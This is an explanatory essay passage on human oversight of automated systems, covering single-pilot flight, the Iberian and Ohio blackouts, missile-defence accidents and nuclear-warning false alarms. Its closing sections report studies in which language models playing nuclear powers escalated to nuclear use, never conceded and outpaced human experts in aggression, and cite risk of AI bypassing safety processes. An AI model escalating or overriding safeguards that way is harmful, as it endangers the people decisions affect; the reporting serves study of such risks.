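The project covered two proposals. In the milder one, extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would rest outside the cockpit for long periods of the cruise while the other flew alone. Long-haul flights often carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting, and under this proposal an airline might need only two. The second proposal would go further and have a single pilot for the whole flight. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions,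 objects to both because they remove trained safety professionals from the cockpit.

A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried out the research. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) evaluated simulator experiments on the milder proposal, covering workload, situation awareness and decision-making in normal flight and during failures. EASA's *Ancillary Report on Task 4* covers fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

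Sleep inertia matters because the resting pilot is the backup. In 2011 the first officer of an Air Canada Boeing 767 woke from a nap over the Atlantic, mistook the planet Venus for an aircraft, and pushed the nose down to avoid a military transport that was safely below. The captain, who was awake in the next seat, pulled the nose back up, but sixteen people were injured.

The consortium's final report, published on 18 June 2025, concluded that safety equivalent to that of a normal crew "can currently not be demonstrated", as quoted in African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. That conclusion concerned the milder proposal, so flying with one pilot throughout is even further off. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current cockpits could not adequately control: incapacitation, fatigue,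 drowsiness and the loss of a second pilot's cross-checks.

The headline overstates the study, which failed to show that safety would be equal but did not show that it would be lower. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the study took the current cockpit design as its reference. EASA paused its work towards new rules. Before it reconsiders, it wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic safety backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

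Airbus has flown an A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls, according to FLYER. In 2023, Airbus tested automatic emergency diversions. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) expects Airbus to continue its research despite the pause. Some light aircraft already have a Garmin emergency system that can choose an airport and land if the pilot is incapacitated.

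The pilots' unions welcomed the result, calling it a validation of their concerns but "not a final verdict" in a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Because the unions want to protect jobs as well as passengers, and airlines want to save on salaries, neither side's confidence means much without data.

There is some data on the risk of pilot incapacitation. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in 2016 that a pilot on a large airliner became incapacitated about once in 34,000 flights, most often because of stomach illness. In February 2024 the first officer of a Lufthansa Airbus lost consciousness while alone in the cockpit because the captain had gone to the lavatory. The aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with no one in control, until the first officer recovered enough to open the door. Optimists about automation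 can cite the autopilot's performance, though the aircraft was in uneventful cruise and nothing else failed.

A pilot alone at the controls can also be a danger. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Unions can cite the crash as a reason never to leave one person alone at the controls. It is also a reason to give the computer authority that no pilot can override, though few pilots would welcome that.

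### The accidents that pilots prevent

The usual argument for removing pilots is that they cause most accidents. In 2007, William Rankin of Boeing attributed roughly 80% of airline accidents to human error and the other 20% to machine failure. The 80% included errors by mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as pilots, which people often leave out when they repeat the figure.

A larger problem is that the figure includes only failures. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a crash, but when a crew deals with a fault and lands normally, the only record may be a line in the maintenance log. Automatic saves are easier to count, so the Air Force can give a number for Auto GCAS, but nobody can give one for saves by pilots.

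The best-known attempt at an estimate is a 2019 NASA report by Jon Holbrook and colleagues. It considers a decade in which airlines made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. An earlier study for the US regulator, based on cockpit observations during normal flights, had found that pilots dealt with equipment malfunctions on about 20% of flights. At that rate, pilots dealt with malfunctions on nearly 49 million flights over the decade, or about 157,000 for every accident involving human error.

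That ratio greatly overstates the number of crashes pilots prevented, because most malfunctions are minor and would not have caused a crash whatever the pilots did. Nobody knows what share of those flights would otherwise have crashed, but the ratio gives a break-even point. If the share was more than one in 157,000, pilots prevented more accidents than human error contributed to. If it was one in 10,000, they prevented almost 4,900, about 16 for each accident that human error contributed to.

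Even a good count of the faults pilots have handled would not settle whether to remove a pilot, since a computer might have handled many of them too. To judge whether one pilot is enough, researchers would need to know how many crashes two pilots prevented that one could not have. They could replay a random sample of real malfunctions in simulators with two pilots, with one, and with automation alone, though measuring outcomes this rare would take many runs.

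When pilots' saves go uncounted, a fault can also stay hidden until it kills someone. On the night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty vane. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too. The crew, with an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit, cut the power to the stabiliser and flew by hand for the rest of the trip. They reported the disagreeing instruments, but not the shaking control column or the switches they had used. Engineers worked on the faults they knew about and cleared the aircraft to fly the next morning.

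## Power grids, automatic protection and the control room

Power grid operators have less time to respond to a failure than an airliner's crew, who can often keep flying while they work out what has failed. Generation has to match demand at every moment, and a fault can disturb generators hundreds of kilometres away within a second. Engineers have therefore automated the fastest responses and left slower tasks to people.

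### Control divided by time

European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (cycles a second), and large generators turn in step with it. If demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. The times below are approximate.

| Time after a disturbance | What acts | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 seconds | Protective relays detect a fault and open circuit breakers | Choose the settings in advance |
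| Up to 30 seconds | Power plants and batteries adjust their output to stop the frequency drifting | Arrange the reserves in advance |
| Up to about 5 minutes | A central computer sends plants new targets to bring the frequency back to 50 hertz | Watch, and intervene if necessary |
| Minutes to hours | Operators switch lines, change exports and start or stop plants | Decide and act |

These layers worked together well in January 2021, when equipment tripped at a Croatian substation and the European grid split in two. ENTSO-E (2021), the association of Europe's transmission grid companies, reported that automatic systems stabilised the grid. Operators then manually brought both halves back to 50 hertz and rejoined them after about an hour.

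Nobody proposes putting a human in the loop for the fastest layer of grid protection, because a fault can do damage before an operator could respond. A short circuit that carries ten times a line's normal current heats the wire a hundred times as fast. A relay and its circuit breaker can cut off the current in about a tenth of a second. If an operator took five seconds to approve the action, fifty times as much heat would build up, and nearby generators could fall out of step with the grid long before that.

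People control this layer through the settings. If an engineer makes a relay too sensitive, it will disconnect healthy equipment, but if the relay waits too long, the equipment may burn. A relay also typically protects one piece of equipment and has no information about how disconnecting it will affect the rest of the grid, a limitation that mattered a great deal in Spain.

### The half-hour before the Iberian blackout

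At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. A panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators published its final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

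Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering net energy. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current. To bring the voltage down, operators can connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

The morning was sunny, with plenty of solar power in the south-west and exports of about 5 gigawatts. Voltage had been fluctuating more than usual since about 9 a.m. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, it briefly approached 435 kilovolts (kV) in part of the 400 kV grid shortly after 10:30. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish power plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left little or no margin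 above Spain's limit.

From 12:03 to 12:08 p.m., power and voltage on the grid swung back and forth about every 1.6 seconds, mainly in Spain and Portugal. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel traced this to unstable power electronics in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, a slower swing, about every five seconds, ran across the whole European grid.

Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol. They reduced Spanish exports, set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power, and connected additional lines within Spain. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports 11 such lines. Operators also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the swings.

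The measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because more lines were each carrying less power. At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kV, so the operators had apparently dealt with the problem.

### Eighty-four seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Smaller wind and solar plants lose 208 MW, and net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW |
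| 12:32:57 | An overvoltage relay near Granada disconnects a transformer carrying 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five areas disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic defences begin disconnecting customers |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco disconnects |
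| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops and the system collapses |

Each disconnection made the next more likely. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so a plant that produced less also absorbed less. Albustami and Taha calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the initial 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) of absorption. Another 165 megavars were lost at once when the Granada transformer disconnected. The voltage rose and tripped relays at other plants, which then stopped absorbing reactive power too.

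When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the 400 kV grid was 417.9 kV, within even Portugal's limit. The relay that disconnected it measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, so an operator watching the main grid would have seen nothing alarming. The panel found relays elsewhere with thresholds lower than the rules required, and some that acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

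The automatic defences of both countries worked as designed but did not suit this emergency. They disconnect customers when the frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. Here, generation was being lost because the voltage was too high. Disconnecting customers left the lines more lightly loaded and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which tended to raise the voltage further.

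More spinning generators would not have been enough either. Their inertia slows changes in frequency, but the panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe even with more inertia. Some commentators blamed a lack of inertia on Spain's reliance on solar power. Larger reserves of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

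Operators in Spain connect shunt reactors manually. At 12:32 only about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel judged manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only generators, direct-current links and fast power electronics could have limited the voltage.

The panel recommends automating the reactors. Judging by its timings, automated reactors would have had to act before those last 38 seconds, while the voltage was starting to climb. They could also cause trouble by repeatedly switching on and off during an oscillation. Janusz Bialek, a power engineer, points out in slides for EPRG (2026), a Cambridge energy policy group, that engineers build delays into voltage-adjusting transformers to avoid unnecessary operations. A slow automatic response can therefore be a design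 choice, made for much the same reason as Uber's one-second delay on braking.

The grid company and the power companies dispute who was at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid, said that its reactors had worked correctly and blamed power plants for absorbing less reactive power than they should have. The panel found that several large conventional plants fell short of the required response, though the rules carried no penalty for this. But ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) also describes a decision by Red Eléctrica. When a plant in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout, the company replaced it overnight, then decided that morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Bialek counts only ten conventional plants providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south.

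Part of the sequence remains uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that some plant owners had no fault recordings, so the panel could not establish why their plants disconnected. Clocks at different sites also did not agree closely enough to put every event in order.

### Restoring supply

The collapse took less than a minute and a half, but restoring supply took most of a day and depended heavily on people. Most power stations need electricity to start up. Spanish operators drew it from France and Morocco, while staff at some plants performed a black start, a start without outside supply. Portugal began with black starts at two plants and connected to Spain at 6:36 p.m.

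After a black start, operators have to add customers in small steps so that demand never exceeds the little generation they have. Several of the islands of supply restarted this way failed, including ones in Galicia and Andalusia, and had to wait for power from neighbouring regions. Phone systems broke down at some plants and local grid companies. Small solar plants that operators could not monitor or control also made the islands unstable. Portugal's grid was back by 12:22 a.m. and Spain's by about 4 a.m.

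### An hour without alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Unlike the Spanish operators, those at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had plenty of time to prevent it but didn't know anything was wrong.

FirstEnergy's alarm software failed at about 2:14 p.m. BTW Media notes that the grid was still within its limits shortly before 3:05, when the company lost its first high-voltage line to contact with a tree. By 3:42 it had lost two more lines to tree contact. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the operators did not know about any of the three losses and took no action. Just before 4:06, a relay responded to heavy current and low voltage on a fourth line as if there were a short circuit, and disconnected the line. The failure then spread through eight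 states and into Canada within minutes.

The operators' best remedy was to cut off some customers around Cleveland. Investigators estimated that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand there before the fourth line failed would have stopped the blackout from spreading. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout could have been prevented.

Bainbridge had warned twenty years earlier that someone has to notice when an alarm fails. In Ohio the computer staff knew that servers had crashed, and restarted them, but did not tell the operators that the alarms had stopped working. Other companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators did not connect the reports and took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid, attributed the blackout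 to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, rather than to the software or the trees.

NERC is right that FirstEnergy could have trimmed its trees and told its operators about the fault. But the alarm failure still matters for judging human oversight, because the operators had an hour, which was ample time to act, but could make little use of it when they didn't know they needed to.

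### Artificial intelligence at the operator's desk

Grid companies have so far used artificial intelligence mostly for forecasting and advice. Britain's system operator, NESO, uses solar forecasts from the non-profit Open Climate Fix, whose software predicts solar output over the next few hours from satellite images of clouds. More accurate forecasts let operators keep fewer gas plants in reserve. If a forecast is wrong, they can usually make up the difference from their remaining reserves.

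TenneT, the Dutch grid company, has developed a tool called GridOptions, which searches for ways to reroute power around lines likely to be overloaded the next day. Operators decide whether to use its suggestions. In 2025, California's grid operator arranged to pilot Genie, a generative AI program that reads reports of planned equipment outages and summarises them for engineers. Both tools keep a person in the loop and leave that person time to check the output. Their most measurable benefits are likely to be savings in money and staff time, because major blackouts are too rare for a short trial to show any effect on them.

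Direct control by learning software has been tested mainly in simulation. RTE, the French grid company, has run competitions in which such software operates a simulated grid. In 2021 it added a rule that the software should warn an imaginary operator when it had low confidence in its actions. Each warning used up part of a limited budget of the operator's attention, so software that issued warnings constantly would soon exhaust the budget. Waymo's cars must similarly choose when to request advice.

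Albustami and Taha propose a tool to prevent cascades like the Spanish one. It uses a conventional mathematical model of the grid rather than machine learning. For each possible event, such as a plant disconnecting or an operator switching a line, it predicts the voltage at every overvoltage relay up to the moment the relay would act. If any relay would trip, the tool looks for the cheapest fast adjustment that would prevent the trip.

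They tested the tool on four standard model grids and on a simulated 2,000-node grid that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. It flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the time a relay takes to act, and never classified a plant as safe if it then disconnected in that time. This is encouraging, but a tool can also avoid misses by raising many false alarms, which operators learn to ignore. It also needs relay settings and measurements that Spanish investigators struggled to obtain even after the blackout. Where those are missing, the tool lists the plant's safety as unknown, which is at least more useful than reporting nothing.

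### What CISA asks of operators

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries jointly issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical plant, such as substations and waterworks. The risks listed in the guidance include a model of an industrial process drifting over time until it no longer matches the plant, and AI bypassing a safety process.

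The guidance sets out four principles for companies that run infrastructure. They should understand the risks of AI and train their staff in them, consider whether a particular use justifies those risks, set up governance and testing, and design the system with oversight and safe ways to fail. People remain responsible for safety under the guidance even when they use advice from AI, and it advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. Operators should be able to question the system's output and keep the plant running without it, which requires them to maintain their manual skills.

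The advice is sensible for forecasts and switching plans, where an operator has minutes or hours. It would be harmful if a company read it as a reason to have people approve every fast action, because Spain's manually operated reactors already had the weakness of depending on a person to act. But fast control does not require AI. A simple controller can connect a reactor when the voltage stays above a set level for a few seconds, and engineers can test that rule far more thoroughly than they can test a neural network. The panel considers the remedies for the Spanish blackout already technically feasible.

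### Could a country still run its grid by hand?

Alarmists fear that infrastructure run without people could fail across a whole country at once, and that nobody would still know how to operate it manually. Evidence from Spain gives the first fear some support. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the voltage rose. Some large conventional plants also appeared to be using the manufacturer's default settings for voltage control. Thousands of machines that share a setting can all respond wrongly in the same way within seconds, and no control room could correct such a common-cause failure one machine at a time.

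Techno-optimists can reply that slow human control also causes blackouts. Spain had unused reactors that someone had to connect manually. In Ohio, an automatic scheme that disconnected customers when the voltage dropped might have contained the failure even if no one in the control room knew about it. Both examples are good arguments for automating particular actions. But automatic relays also spread both blackouts, so neither example supports automating everything and removing the operators.

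The second fear is harder to judge from these blackouts, because each grid still had people who could restart it. A cyberattack in Ukraine gives better evidence. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three regional power companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. Restoring supply would have taken much longer if the companies had dismissed those staff or installed equipment that only a computer could operate.

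Maintaining such skills costs money and brings no visible benefit in most years. The Iberian panel recommends realistic black-start tests and joint restoration exercises at least every three years. That would be an improvement, though an operator could still spend a whole career without restarting a real grid. It is also much less practice than Bainbridge recommended, which was a short period of manual control in every shift.

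## Missile defence and nuclear warning

Crews who watch for missiles practise far more often than grid operators restart a grid, but nearly always against simulated attacks, so they learn to recognise attacks better than false alarms. When an alarm comes, they may have minutes or only seconds to decide whether it is real, and a mistake either way can kill people.

### The false alarm of September 1983

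Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a command centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The data came from satellites designed to detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles. The false alarm is usually attributed to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

The duty officer was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. His job was to assess the warning and report it to his superiors, and he had no power to launch anything. He told them the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radars, which were more reliable and would have detected incoming missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

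The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that he later became known as "the man who saved the world from nuclear war". That description assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone, which some specialists on Soviet forces dispute. They say the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after warheads had exploded on its soil, using whatever forces survived. The computer also sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it. At most, they could have issued a preliminary order preparing the forces to retaliate.

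If this is right, Petrov's report did not determine whether there was a war, but it may still have prevented a dangerous preliminary order three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov deserves credit for his judgement either way, because he could not know what his superiors would do with a confirmed warning.

But his success is weak evidence about human judgement in general. No real nuclear attack has ever followed a warning, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would also have a perfect record. Past warnings are evidence of whether people catch false alarms (*d* in the veto calculation), but not of how often they would dismiss a real attack (*f*).

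Petrov doubted his warning mainly because he expected a real attack to be large. The same reasoning would have led him to believe an earlier false alarm. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, which then displayed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD's staff checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

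### The airliner that USS Vincennes shot down

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the Vincennes hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes used the Aegis combat system, which combines a powerful radar with computers that track many targets at once. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the system's recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings show that the airliner stayed in its assigned corridor and climbed continuously until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

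The crew made its first mistake soon after the airliner took off. An operator querying the airliner's transponder received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment set to the area around the airfield while the airliner flew away from it. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and most of the team believed this from then on.

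Then a petty officer began reporting, more and more loudly, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his display showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same figures on his console but passed on the report without checking them. He later said he had relied on people he knew to be reliable. A medical team suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack misreads the evidence to fit it.

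The captain, Will Rogers, had held his fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, although his adviser wanted to engage it. By the time it was about ten miles away, he had less than a minute to decide whether to fire.

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not been decisive, because the aircraft was still closing on a ship in a gunfight and had ignored repeated warnings. Both concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably given what he knew. But David Carlson, the captain of a nearby American frigate, later wrote that he had tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

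The false information also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first said that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor.

The ship's computer held the correct data, but its designers had made the data hard to use. The large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. Operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in software development contributed to this accident and to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. One later reconstruction suggests that the false reports came from a change in track numbers. Aegis had given the airliner a new number and reassigned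 its old one to a distant American jet that was descending, so someone who looked up the old number would have read the jet's altitude.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The two modes differ in the same way as levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Automatic mode exists because ballistic missiles can arrive too fast for an operator to work through each stage of an engagement.

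On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the system's computer wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, rather than the few that Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent.

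An automatic identification signal from the aircraft would have prevented the error, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the pilots no warning. The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted signal that every coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little idea what else was flying nearby.

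The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

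Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before any shot. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes how this failed within two weeks. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found a US Navy F-18 instead of a missile and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

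Hawley doubts the crew ever knew they were firing at an aircraft. The officer's order removed the last obstacle to an automatic shot, although he thought he was keeping a human in the loop. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. The board blamed the shootdowns on three broader failings:

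- The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Patriot, surveillance aircraft and warships did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training that taught operators to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack rather than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The third failing is partly statistical. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two wrong shots were only about one for every 20,000 flights. But Patriot fired at so few real missiles that these were two of its eleven engagements. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can produce a large share of wrong shots. People make this kind of mistake too. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

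The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that operators need to question the system but doubts they can do so reliably without much more training. In his experience, the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

Stricter human control can also make missile defence too slow. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get its approval before every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often not enough time to get such approval before a ballistic missile lands. Iraq fired no more missiles at the defended areas, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

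### Why Petrov's example is a poor guide

Petrov had several minutes, a second set of sensors to check the satellites against, and good reason to think a real attack would look different. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had one minute and no reliable picture of the surrounding air traffic. The crew of the Vincennes had accurate data but were in a gunfight and expected an air attack.

A rule that a person must approve every shot would not have saved the airliner or the Tornado, because people chose to fire at both. It might not have saved the F-18 either, since the commanders thought they already had such a safeguard. A working identification signal, narrower criteria or a data link would have helped in Kuwait. On the Vincennes, an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have been enough.

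These cases can't show how often operators help overall, because most successes go uncounted, as with airline pilots. Petrov's became public only after the Cold War. But the cases show that the same instruction, telling operators to watch the machine and use their judgement, can prevent a disaster in one control room and lead to one in another.

### Could automated forces start a war by accident?

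Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, popularised the idea of a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018). In a flash war, rival countries' automated defences would react to one another and escalate the fighting before any leader understood what was happening. Scharre compared this to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices.

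If each side's system took two seconds to detect the other's last move and answer with something slightly stronger, ten moves, from jamming a radar to striking an airfield, would take 20 seconds. Captain Rogers had about four minutes between learning of the airliner and firing at it, which was not enough time for his crew to correct one mistake. Such an exchange could escalate even if each system did what its own government wanted, much as the grid in Spain collapsed while each relay protected its own equipment.

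The stock market recovered partly because an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Rival armies have no shared exchange to do this, so they would have to agree on limits beforehand or build pauses into their own systems. A country that expects its enemy to ignore the pause has a strong reason not to do either.

There is little evidence for the argument, because no flash war has happened. In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, reported on a war game set in East Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

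Others reply that automation can give leaders more time. Crowe's review of the Vincennes case made this point about Aegis, whose long-range radar normally detects aircraft early and gives operators longer to gather information and think. The radar could not provide that extra time near Bandar Abbas because the airfield was so close. Better sensors and faster analysis can also clear up an ambiguous warning while leaders are still deciding, as the ground radars did in 1983.

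In *The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman describes Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for nuclear retaliation that entered service in the 1980s. If leaders activated it in a crisis and a nuclear attack then killed them, a small crew in a deep bunker could order the surviving missiles to launch. In theory, this reduced the pressure on leaders to launch on an uncertain warning, because they could be sure of retaliation even if they died. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but kept the human crew.

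The reply is strongest for machines that only gather and analyse information, and the flash-war argument for machines that also choose and carry out the response. A country could get the benefit of automating information-gathering and analysis without the risk of automating the response. The danger is also greater in conventional fighting at close range than in a decision to launch nuclear missiles, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. But if a conventional war escalated in seconds, leaders could face the nuclear decision much sooner than they expected.

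### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have recently started testing how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in international crises. In the most detailed of these experiments, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself.

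On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, with no indication to the opponent that the change was unintended.

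| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, a figure that covers threats and displays, such as putting forces on alert, as well as attacks. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulated accidents made its already extreme choices more severe. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

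GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This suggests that a model that seems cautious in one test may behave very differently under time pressure. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they belonged to.

The experiment was also small, with only 21 games, and each percentage in the table is based on just 14 appearances by a model. The models were playing characters in a game with winners and losers, which may have encouraged them to treat a concession as a defeat. Newer models have since replaced all three. No people played the same games for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared earlier models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were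 significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario strongly affected their behaviour.

A larger experiment in 2025 used written questions instead of a continuing game. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios written with experts. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation noticeably more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This design gives steadier averages, but it can't show how two models would escalate in response to each other over many turns. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests from escalation to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

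None of these experiments shows what would happen if a model advised a real leader, who could ignore it. But they give governments a reason to test how a model behaves under pressure before using its advice, especially since people tend to accept a machine's recommendations too readily.

### Pledges to keep nuclear decisions human

Several governments have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises cover different parts of the process.

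| Commitment | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Critical information, the decision and its execution |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
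| United States law, December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution, along with weapon safeguards and the checking of orders |

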